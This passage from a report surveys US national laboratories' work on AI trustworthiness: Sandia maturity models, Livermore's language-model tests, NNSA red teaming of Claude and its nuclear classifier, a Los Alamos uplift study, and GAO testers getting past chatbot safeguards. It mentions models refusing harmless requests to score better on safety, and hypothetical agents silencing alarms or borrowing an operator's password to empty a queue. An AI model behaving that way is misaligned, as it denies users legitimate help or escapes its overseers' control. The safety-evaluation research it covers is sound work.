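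Explainability is the new element. Goode, a Sandia statistician, drafted levels for it with Acquesta and other colleagues in *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (2024). At level 0, developers may use a "black box", a model whose workings people cannot follow, without justifying the choice. At level 3, they must rigorously justify choosing it over a simpler model, assess explanations of both single outputs and the whole model, and bring in reviewers from another institution. The team wants explanations assessed because they only approximate the model, and acknowledges that the field has no agreed standards for them.

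Acquesta applies the method to an epidemic. A traditional simulation divides the population into groups, such as infected and recovered, and uses equations to move people between them. If those equations leave something out, a neural network can learn a correction from data:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = f(u;\,p) + \mathrm{NN}(u;\,\theta)$$

Here *u* is the number of people in each group, *f* is the known equations with parameters *p*, and NN is the network's correction, with weights *θ*. The correction may bring the simulation closer to reality, but it adds uncertainty about the network's weights and design. Mathematicians have proved that some network can approximate almost any correction, but training may fail to find that network, so the proof is poor evidence that any particular trained network approximates the correction well.

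### The Trust Maturity Model

Sandia's other proposal covers AI systems in general, including chatbots. *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems* (Steinmetz, 2024), a poster for NNSA's nonproliferation research program, listed seven dimensions with four levels each. In 2025, nine researchers, most of them from Sandia, reduced the dimensions to five by combining bias with robustness and safety with security. They renamed it the Trust Calibration Maturity Model because the goal is for people to trust a system as much as it deserves and no more. The criteria summarized below come from *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025). At level 1, developers have not addressed the dimension in any useful way.

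| Dimension | Level 2 (basic) | Level 3 (systematic) | Level 4 (comprehensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Developers know how the system does on a similar task | They have measured it on the actual task and estimated the uncertainty | They also know the sources of uncertainty and how well people do the job with the system's help |
| Bias and robustness | They have identified the main biases and measured at least one kind of bias and one of robustness | They have measured several kinds and told users when to avoid the system | They have measured every known kind and the error that known biases cause |
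| Transparency | Users have a rough idea of how the system reaches its outputs | Users have an approximate but faithful idea, and developers have studied the workings systematically | Users have an accurate idea and know the reasons for outputs |
| Safety and security | Some protections exist, but users cannot check them | Red teams have tested the protections, trusted parties keep users' inputs private, and users know where the training data came from | The system stops even sophisticated misuse, and trusted parties manage all known threats |
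| Usability | The system has a basic interface and some training or documentation | Developers have tested the interface on users and improved it | The interface adapts to each user |

The model's grid of levels comes from simulation, and Steinmetz and colleagues cite the 2007 table. Both are used to grade the evidence about a system rather than the system itself. A crack detector that misses half of all cracks could reach level 4 for performance if its developers know that rate precisely enough.

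A system gets a level only if it meets every criterion for that level. Steinmetz and colleagues scored GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, as an aid for a nonproliferation analyst with questions about nuclear science. It got level 3 for usability; level 2 for performance, for bias and robustness, and for safety and security; and level 1 for transparency. The model could explain its answers, but it stayed at level 1 for transparency solely because OpenAI kept the weights private. Almost any closed commercial model would get the same transparency score.

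They also scored a set of models that find the arrival times of earthquake waves in Italian recordings. These models got level 3 for performance, level 2 for transparency and level 1 for everything else. The researchers sensibly keep the five scores separate. Adding them up would put ChatGPT ahead, 10 to 8, although only the earthquake models had performance results for the actual task.

### An invented example: flagging faulty parts

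Suppose a factory makes steel brackets for aircraft. A model checks a photograph of each bracket and flags any that look cracked. An inspector examines the flagged brackets, and the rest go straight to the customer. The factory and its figures are invented, but the levels come from Sandia.

The vendor has tested the model only on photographs of other metal parts, so performance is at level 2. To reach level 3, the factory could test the model on 300 of its own cracked brackets. If the model missed nine, the estimated miss rate would be 3 percent, and the true rate would probably be between 1 and 6 percent. Level 4 would require testing the inspector and the model together, because an inspector who sees too many false alarms may start to approve brackets without checking them properly.

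The factory knows that the model misses more cracks in steel from one of its two suppliers, so it has identified and measured a bias. It has never measured robustness, which level 2 also requires, so the score for bias and robustness is 1. Repeating the test with a dimmer lamp might take an afternoon and would raise the score to 2. To reach level 3, the factory would have to vary several conditions, such as the camera angle and the amount of grease on the metal, and tell inspectors when the model is unreliable.

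The model scores level 2 for transparency because it outlines each suspected crack and engineers have casually looked at a dozen outlines. They could test it more thoroughly by covering the suspected crack in each of several hundred photographs and checking whether the flag disappears. If it doesn't, the model may be responding to something else, such as the supplier's stamp. Reporting the results to the inspectors would help raise the score to level 3.

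Safety and security are at level 1 because anyone on the factory's network can change how readily the model flags a bracket as cracked. Passwords and some basic protection supplied by the vendor would raise the score to 2. Level 3 would require a red team, which might try to get a cracked bracket past the camera or replace its photograph with one of a sound bracket. Adversarial training could help against the first attack but not the second. Usability is at level 2 because the inspectors have a simple screen and a short manual. Proper trials with inspectors could raise that score.

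The scores are therefore 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2. The factory can use them to see where a little work would help most, but not to decide whether to use the model, because Sandia's researchers set no pass mark and consider level 1, 2 or 3 the right target in many cases. The older simulation table gives more guidance on that decision. The factory ships unflagged brackets without any other check, and a cracked one could bring down an aircraft, so the model would need to meet level 3, the table's highest, which includes independent review. If an inspector examined every bracket anyway and used the model as a second opinion, weaker evidence might be enough.

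The Trust Calibration Maturity Model does not require independent review. An "expert familiar with the AI system" scores it, and may well be its developer. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria are subjective. They do not report whether two experts would give the same system the same scores, or whether people who see the scores make better decisions, though either would be fairly easy to test.

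### Use in real decisions

No laboratory has publicly described a decision that depended on one of these scores. Steinmetz and colleagues say their model is "tremendously useful" in conversations between developers and users, but the two cases they published are demonstrations.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes the work closest to real use, a project on monitoring the nuclear stockpile. A classifier sorted electrical or other signals recorded when staff operated components without destroying them. Following the simulation method, the team examined noise in the training data and separated unavoidable uncertainty from the kind that more data could reduce. The laboratory hoped this would let it use such models on costly or high-stakes problems. It has not published whether the classifier's output ever affected a decision about a weapon,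 and it might well keep such a decision secret.

Acquesta gave Sandia a five-year goal of moving "towards a trusted AI certification process". Two years later, in May 2026, the laboratory went to a Washington exhibition to demonstrate AI tools for computer-aided design and for protecting sensitive data. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026) calls these tools "trusted" but gives no maturity score for any of them.

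### Whether the method suits language models

One objection is that engineers who validate a simulation know the physics and the range of conditions in which they will use it. If tests support the bracket simulation up to 100 degrees, the laws of mechanics give some reason to trust it at 120. A language model contains no such laws in a form anyone can check, and its users can ask it anything.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) argues that validating a machine learning model is very different overall from validating a simulation, although some standard checks still work unchanged. A simulation is built from a mathematical description of the real world, whereas a machine learning model is built from data.

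Sandia's researchers are aware of the problem. Acquesta responds by starting with scientific machine learning, in which a model replaces or corrects part of a simulation and known equations may still be part of the model. Goode and colleagues ask whether their levels could apply to machine learning more generally, and leave the question open. Their later poster, *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability* (2025), still deals with scientific models. A subcommittee of ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, faces the same difficulty in trying to write a credibility framework for machine learning. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* lists serving so many fields with one framework among the main challenges.

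Steinmetz and colleagues come closest to an answer for language models. They score a system only for a stated task, so ChatGPT would need a separate score for each use. Stating the task limits the range of use on paper, but "nuclear science question answering" is still much broader than photographs of one kind of bracket under one lamp. They suggest NuclearQA, a set of 100 questions, as a better test. Even a model that answered all 100 correctly could have an error rate of up to about 3 percent on similar questions, and the test would not measure its accuracy on different ones.

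The objection is weaker for narrow models. The crack detector has no equations for cracks either, but the factory controls the camera and lighting and can test most of the conditions in which the model will be used. Asking for more evidence as the consequences grow is also good advice for any system, whether or not it is based on physics. Sandia's approach therefore looks reasonable for narrow tasks, but for language models in open-ended use it provides good questions without a reliable way to answer them.

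### Livermore's tests of language models

Researchers at Livermore assessed trustworthiness by testing many models on many qualities. Bhavya Kailkhura, a researcher there, co-wrote two studies that appeared at a 2024 machine learning conference. Both tested models that are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

*TrustLLM*, which Lehigh University led, proposed eight qualities of a trustworthy language model. It used more than 30 datasets to test 16 models, including ChatGPT, Vicuna and Llama 2, on six of those qualities: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness to unexpected data, privacy and "machine ethics", which includes recognizing that a request implies harm to someone. The other two, accountability and transparency, are harder to measure in such large models.

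Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported mixed results. Most models refused to reveal private information when told to follow a privacy policy, but the best model at recognizing stereotypes was right only 65 percent of the time. Models did better on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones, which is a little worrying because most people ask open-ended questions. Closed commercial models tended to outperform open ones. Some models scored higher on safety partly because they refused harmless requests. The team concluded that none of the 16 models was truly trustworthy. On Sandia's scale, results like these would usually support only level 2 for performance, because they come from general tests and not from a user's own task.

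*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), the other study, examined how compressing a model to make it faster and cheaper affects its trustworthiness. It covered five compression methods and three models. Some methods use pruning, which removes the less important weights, and others use quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Quantization generally did less damage to trustworthiness than pruning. On some tasks, models with 4 bits per weight did better than those with either 3 or 8, and compressed models occasionally did better than the original. But the same compressed model could do well on ethics and fairness and badly on privacy.

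A laboratory that tests a full-size model to support a maturity score and then compresses it to fit on a drone should repeat the tests, because the compressed version is in effect a different model.

*TrustVis* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) automates more of this work, evaluating language models mainly for safety and robustness. None of the researchers works at a national laboratory. For "high regret" uses, in which a wrong decision could endanger people or cost a great deal, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wants "rigorous guarantees on robustness, fairness, and privacy", which an average over 30 datasets cannot provide.

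### Agreeing on the words

Livermore and Sandia also define "safety" differently. In Livermore's account of *TrustLLM*, it means resistance to manipulation and exploitation. Steinmetz and colleagues define it as preventing the system from causing harm, and put protection from tampering under "security". A sponsor who received a "safety" score from each laboratory could easily compare two different things.

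In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft vocabulary of adversarial machine learning. Luke Richards and eight colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory urged NIST to broaden its terms from attacks to the whole field of secure AI. Richards argued in *Guiding Artificial Intelligence Terminology Standards* (2023) that researchers and their sponsors both go to NIST for exact definitions, and that shared definitions can provide a foundation for testing. The team also hoped to influence NIST's separate framework for managing AI risks.

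NIST's 2025 edition still leaves out failures that occur without an adversary, so the laboratory evidently did not get the wider scope it wanted. Its comments may still have improved individual definitions. In the example of the invented factory, the edition has terms for a saboteur who alters the photographs but none for a dim lamp.

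## Testing done with other agencies and AI companies

The laboratories also help other agencies and AI companies test commercial models, sometimes before release. Much of this work concerns weapons, so the testers often withhold the results. The public learns about the tests mainly from agency notices and company reports, which are good evidence that a test took place but weaker evidence of how the model performed.

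### The TRAINS task force

In November 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force to coordinate this testing across the government. The institute chaired it, and the first members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); the National Institutes of Health; and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

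The members were to develop new ways of evaluating models, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises together. Their subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Most of this work concerns misuse. Pooling staff makes sense here because an AI specialist who has never worked on weapons can't easily tell whether a chatbot's answer about them is dangerous or only sounds dangerous.

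NIST did not name the ten laboratories, but Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024) identifies that laboratory as one of them. Its representatives were Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI, and Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist. Baweja expected to help evaluate models before their release and work out whether people could use them to do harm. Psychology is relevant to this work because the danger depends on what a person can do with a model as well as on what the model can produce.

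The task force continued after the commerce secretary re-established its founding institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In May 2026, NIST reported that TRAINS had kept growing under the center and had participants from more than ten agencies, but it did not update the number of laboratories.

The center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). TRAINS probably still exists, but NIST confirmed its existence before these changes.

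The center has $10 million a year, less than half of what CESER alone had for AI in 2026, so it has good reason to rely on other agencies' experts and computers. The Department of Energy lets several agencies use its AI testbeds, some of which can hold classified data, and works with them on red teaming for risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

### Who supplied what

More is public about the work that NNSA and the laboratories did directly with two companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with NNSA on nuclear weapons. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, worked with Los Alamos on biology. Both companies also supplied models for a large event where scientists tried them on their own research.

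| Work | Model | Who wrote the questions or tasks | What the testers measured | What the partners published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear red teaming, from April 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic | NNSA staff | Whether people could get dangerous nuclear information from Claude | That the testing took place, without results |
| Nuclear classifier, announced August 2025 | A classifier built by Anthropic | Anthropic, using examples from NNSA | How often it labeled conversations correctly | Error rates, without the prompts |
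| Biology study, 2024 to 2025 | OpenAI's models; the plan named GPT-4o | Los Alamos designed the experiment | How well people did laboratory tasks with a model's help | A general finding, without figures |
| AI Jam Session, February 2025 | Claude 3.7 from Anthropic and o3-mini from OpenAI | The scientists who took part | How useful the models were for research | Participants' impressions |

### Nuclear weapons and Claude

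Nuclear risks are unusually hard for an AI company to test by itself because much of the information that would make an answer dangerous is classified. Anthropic's staff might not know whether Claude had revealed a real secret or made a plausible mistake.

NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. It later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program that was to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for such an advanced model. The testers looked for ways to misuse Claude, for example to develop a weapon. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published how often the testers succeeded.

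After a year of red teaming, the partners began to build a safeguard. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.
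3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some benign.
4. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked the results against the correct labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the cycle.

Because the prompts were invented, NNSA did not have to share classified material and Anthropic did not have to share its users' conversations.

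Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, published on August 21, 2025, reported that the classifier labeled the other 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts benign.

A reader can work out roughly how many of the prompts were harmful. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, the share of harmful prompts, *h*, must satisfy

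$$0.052\,h = 0.038, \qquad h \approx 0.73$$

The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would have included about 80 benign ones. A classifier that flags none of 80 benign prompts could still have an actual false alarm rate of almost 4 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

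That uncertainty matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. As with SelfGrader, even a low false alarm rate could therefore produce more false alarms than correct detections.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic used it to monitor a share of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some users who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know that the company had switched it on. Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic and does not describe testing any prompts written specifically to evade the classifier, so a determined attacker might get past it more than 5.2 percent of the time.

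These figures describe only the classifier and don't measure how much Claude could help someone build a weapon. The method could be useful to other companies, and Anthropic planned to share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Anthropic thanks the Energy Department's laboratories for their part in the work but doesn't name them. At least one laboratory is also a customer. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* describes how Livermore's scientists use Claude in their research. A customer has a strong interest in finding faults in a product it depends on, but may be less keen to publicize them.

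### Biology at the bench

Researchers had already tested whether GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, could help people get information relevant to biological threats. They found a "mild uplift", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024). Uplift is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they can do without it. Those tests included only written tasks.

Writing about an experiment is much easier than doing one. OpenAI (2024) gives the example of mass spectrometry, a way of identifying molecules by their mass. Someone may be able to write out every step and still fail with a real sample. GPT-4o's ability to take in speech and images as well as text was another reason for a practical test, since a novice could show it the equipment through a camera and ask what had gone wrong.

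In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study in a physical laboratory to measure how much GPT-4o improved people's accuracy and their chances of finishing biological tasks. They planned to have experts and novices use the model's help on safe tasks, such as putting foreign genes into an organism, growing cells, and separating them in a centrifuge. These would stand in for more complex tasks with dangerous uses. Los Alamos's recently formed AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group led the lab's side of the work.

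A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) described how nonexperts, guided by AI, learned to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin and to purify the insulin. OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked. Los Alamos designed the experiment, and an ethics board at the laboratory approved it. Los Alamos paid for its part with LDRD money, so OpenAI was not simply buying a service.

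The laboratory concluded that AI can raise the skills of novices in complex experiments, for good or harmful purposes. But its account does not include the number of participants, how many succeeded, or how people did without AI. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how much the AI helped. Suppose 12 of 20 novices make insulin with a chatbot's help. The chatbot has made a large difference if only four of another 20 succeed with a textbook and a search engine, but very little if 11 do. The researchers planned to measure uplift, so they may well have these figures.

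Even full results would leave some doubt about how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Making insulin in bacteria is a standard procedure described in many textbooks, so a model may explain it better than it could a rare and secret one. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably help novices more. The public account also omits the experts in OpenAI's original plan, who might gain more from a model than novices do because they can recognize its mistakes.

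### The AI Jam Session

In February 2025, more than a thousand scientists from across the national laboratories spent a day trying out models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session." Nearly 250 people from Los Alamos and Sandia took part, and the other participating laboratories included Oak Ridge, Livermore and Pacific Northwest, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025). The purpose was to find out how useful the models were to scientists, not to test their security, although the event involved the same companies as the security testing and the organizers collected data on how the models performed.

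The participants brought problems from their own fields. Russell Bent, a mathematician, asked a model to summarize published methods for optimizing natural gas networks and then to write code for one. The model correctly identified many of the methods, and the code fitted directly into his existing program. Kipton Barros, who works on theoretical physics, found the models useful for exploring unfamiliar subjects but was still concerned about their reliability. Having experts check answers in their own fields is a reasonable way to judge usefulness, though scientists who enjoyed the day may have rated the models too generously.

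The jam session should not count as evidence that the laboratories have checked these models for danger, because a good result there could be a bad one in a security test. A model that expertly solved every problem would have pleased users at the session, but the same skill with weapon design problems would alarm NNSA.

### Laboratories in the federal testing of 2026

The clearest way for a laboratory to test a current commercial model is through CAISI. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies could take part and regularly gave feedback through TRAINS,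 and the agreements allowed for classified testing.

NIST did not name any national laboratory in that announcement, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 40 evaluations involved one. When a company credits "CAISI" with testing its model, laboratory staff may have done some of the work.

A month later, President Trump created a separate process for cyber risks. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told the Treasury, NSA and CISA to develop a classified way to measure how capable AI models are at cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. If a model is capable enough, the NSA director designates it a "covered frontier model". The order also called for a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

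The order doesn't mention the Energy Department or its laboratories, but it allows for coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate", which could include them. The detailed framework might clarify whether they are included. The administration finished it in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

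One objection to this process is that NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, in secret, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

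The four centers named as candidates are the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Sixteen of the Energy Department's laboratories have the same legal status but were not named, probably because the four centers already work with the agencies in charge of the process. Any claim that the energy laboratories are independent would also need more care, since some of them use the AI companies' models or do joint research with the companies.

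*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies agreed to another form of outside checking in September. Under the voluntary White House accord, each company is to control and monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all this. The accord does not appoint a common government auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

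A company could in principle hire a national laboratory to evaluate its AI models, but the ban on laboratories competing with private firms could be an obstacle, because private firms already do this work. A laboratory would have the strongest case where it offers something private firms cannot, such as staff cleared to know how nuclear weapons work.

So far, the accord's successor is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4 to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury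 Secretary Bessent. None of these officials is from the Energy Department, though the force may have other members.

The force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and recommend a federal response, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. The report could still lead to a formal role for the laboratories in testing. For now, their role in testing commercial models depends on TRAINS and on agreements with particular agencies and companies.

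### When a company reports a test without its results

If a company announces only that government experts tested its new model for nuclear and biological risks before release, that is decent evidence that the experts had access to some version of the model, but not that the model passed. The tests may not have had a passing standard. The June executive order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance, and CAISI's agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a company can release its model whatever the evaluators found.

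The announcement may also leave out which version of the model the testers used. If the company removed the safeguards, the test measured what the model is capable of, and the public version may refuse many of the same requests. If the safeguards were in place, the test measured how well they worked against those testers. The results also depend on the time available, since a team will usually find less in an afternoon than in a year.

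A lack of published results is weak evidence of whether a model did well or badly. NNSA would have good reason to withhold a bad result, because it might tell people where to get help with a weapon. It might also withhold a good one, because a list of the model's wrong answers could help a specialist work out the right ones. A company that is free to publish has reason to advertise a good result, so its silence is slightly more worrying, but outsiders often don't know whether the company or the agency decided to withhold the results.

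Anthropic and NNSA built a classifier after a year of red teaming, which suggests that they took the risk seriously. The classifier does not prove that the testers got anything dangerous out of Claude, since Anthropic may have been preparing for more capable models.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. In less than 12 hours of testing on each, its investigators got past the safeguards and obtained information that could help someone attack people with explosives or damage the power grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The office published its results but withheld its prompts and did not identify the platforms in its detailed findings. It also acknowledged that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms.

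CAISSI and Scale AI took a similar approach with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models on it. The models were generally right about half the time, the best were right about two-thirds of the time, and they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale keeps the test data private so developers cannot train models on it.

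A company that works with a national laboratory could at least publish the laboratory's name, the model version, the subject of the test, the hours spent on it, and any changes it made afterwards, since few of these details would help anyone build a weapon.

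## How much of the work concerns misalignment

In a count of 21 public projects, platforms and papers from Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Livermore and Sandia, none has misalignment as its stated aim. Nine are mainly about attacks on AI, eight about whether models are reliable, three about using AI to defend other systems, and one about misuse.

### The count

| Laboratory | AI defending other systems | Attacks on AI | Misuse | Reliability | Misalignment |
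|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 0 | 4: Photon, Lantern, SelfGrader, adversarial patches | 0 | 1: assurance for Air Force vehicles | None found |
| Pacific Northwest | 0 | 1: comments on NIST's vocabulary | 1: TRAINS task force | 0 | Not searched |
| Livermore | 0 | 2: robustness of image classifiers, Mjölnir | 0 | 3: *TrustLLM*, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Stormbreaker | None found |
| Sandia | 3: CyPhyAI, CALYPSO, GANDALF | 2: STAISYS, review of supply chain threats | 0 | 4: credibility technical basis, explainability levels, Trust Calibration Maturity Model, stockpile classifier | None found |
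| Total | 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 | None found |

An item counts if one of the four laboratories runs it, takes part in it, or employs at least one of its authors. A stricter rule that required a laboratory to lead the work would exclude SelfGrader and *TrustLLM*, which are mainly the work of universities. Two versions of the same work count once. The count leaves out research areas in which a laboratory names no project, such as CAISER's TinyML. It also leaves out AI tools for science, such as Livermore's project to design explosives. Other laboratories, including Argonne and Los Alamos, are not covered.

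Each item goes in one column according to its stated aim. If the testers play an attacker, the item goes under attacks on AI, even when they are looking for unsafe behavior. This includes jailbreaks. The misuse column is for work on what a person could do with a model's answers. An item counts as misalignment only if its authors ask whether a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

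STAISYS is the only one of Sandia National Laboratories' four AI-FORTS projects in which the AI is the target. The other three, CyPhyAI, CALYPSO and GANDALF, use AI to defend the grid, though Sandia's stated goals for them include some questions of reliability.

Mjölnir is harder to classify. A utility that uploads its alarm-sorting model learns how likely the model is to behave unsafely, but Mjölnir's users find this out by attacking the model. A model that has learned to silence alarms because doing so raises its score will silence them even when no one is attacking, so a good result against attackers would give little reassurance about this kind of misalignment.

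Stormbreaker comes closest to misalignment research. The U.S. Department of Energy wants it to help users understand whether, how and why a model succeeds. For example, if a utility asked an agent to clear a queue of alarms, the agent could get the faults repaired, silence the alarms, or borrow an operator's password and change the rule that sets them off. A test of ability would count all three as successes because each empties the queue. A test for misalignment would have to record which method the agent chose and whether anyone had authorized it. Users could probably set up Stormbreaker to do this. But the department's stated purpose is to find out what these systems can do, where they are reliable and how adversaries could use them, so this report classifies Stormbreaker as reliability work.

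Someone else applying these rules would probably classify a few items differently. For example, the Air Force partnership could go under attacks because it is partly meant to help systems meet the Pentagon's security rules. Moving both of Livermore's testbeds to misalignment would put two of the 21 items in that category, which is about the most a generous reading could support.

The lack of misalignment work in the sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If misalignment made up 13 percent of the laboratories' work in this field, a random sample of 21 items would still include none of it about one time in 20 (0.87<sup>21</sup> ≈ 0.05). This sample is far from random. It contains work the laboratories chose to publicize, mostly under words like "security", "attack" and "trust", which probably inflates the share for attacks on AI.

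### The search for misalignment research

Six searches for misalignment research at Oak Ridge, Livermore and Sandia found none. Relevant subjects would have included deception, loss of control, agents that exceed their authority, and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended job. This is only weak evidence that the labs do no such research, because the indexes can't be searched by employer. The searches could easily have missed a paper on deceptive models by nine university researchers and one from Sandia. They did not cover Pacific Northwest.

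The AI headlines from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory mostly concern scientific and engineering uses, such as predicting protein structures and speeding up the inspection of manufactured parts. The closest they come to alignment research is a notice that the lab's applied computing center has used "sparse autoencoders and concept bottlenecks" on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. A sparse autoencoder splits the activity inside a network into parts that people can often name. A concept bottleneck makes a model derive its answer from concepts that people chose in advance.

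Either technique might reveal that a model has the wrong aim. For example, the alarm sorter's developers would have good reason to worry if they found a strong internal signal for "this will close the alarm" and none for "this will repair the fault". But the same techniques can also show whether a model of a material has learned sensible physics, and the notice does not mention misalignment, so the count excludes this work.

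Livermore researchers also had papers at three large machine learning conferences between December 2025 and July 2026. The count leaves these out because a paper's aim is hard to judge from its title. One paper at the July conference presents a benchmark for long chains of reasoning, according to the laboratory. Alignment researchers sometimes read a model's reasoning for signs of deception, so they might find the benchmark useful even if its developers only wanted to measure how well models reason.

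### What the laboratories' leaders worry about

Public statements by the laboratories' leaders fit the count quite well. Soon after CAISER opened, Inside Defense reported that the center's experts considered data poisoning of language models and adversaries' exploitation of existing flaws the most pressing risks. They were also concerned about deepfakes. Begoli and a colleague spent about two hours and $10 making a video of a nonexistent person from their merged faces and Begoli's voice. Begoli estimated that debunking it would take months and more than $100,000, according to GovCIO Media.

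Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for national security* divides the risks into misuse of AI and threats to AI systems. Both usually involve a person who means harm, so misalignment does not clearly fit either category.

Shaun Gleason, director of Oak Ridge's Science-Security Initiative, called more broadly for tools against threats that are "both faced by and emanate from AI systems". He seems to have had human opponents in mind, although threats that emanate from AI systems could well include misalignment. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, he went on to compare AI security to a cat-and-mouse game with adversaries who want to disrupt, destroy and misuse AI.

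Begoli came closer to discussing misalignment when he called AI "a self-acting system" with more potential and more threats than ordinary software, according to GovCIO Media's *Energy Lab Officials Highlight Importance of AI Security*. At the same event, Sadovnik said that he could build an AI model without knowing exactly how it was learning. He wanted to make sure that the AI itself is secure and that people are "secure from what AI can be doing." An alignment researcher could have said much the same. CAISER's leaders are evidently aware of the problem but have not made it the subject of a public project.

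At Pacific Northwest, Courtney Corley, who directs the Center for AI, told reporters that nearly all AI systems have "inherent biases and inherent security flaws". Corley wanted the laboratories to evaluate whether models could expose information about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which concerns misuse. Corley also wanted to ensure that systems are "doing the things that we expect them to", according to FedScoop's *Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wants to curb AI's worst side effects*. Taken literally, that aim covers misalignment as well as any ordinary bug.

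Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) wrote that commercial companies had not yet produced effective solutions for AI safety and security, and gave this as a reason to do its own fundamental research. The same reasoning would justify research on misalignment.

### Why there is so little

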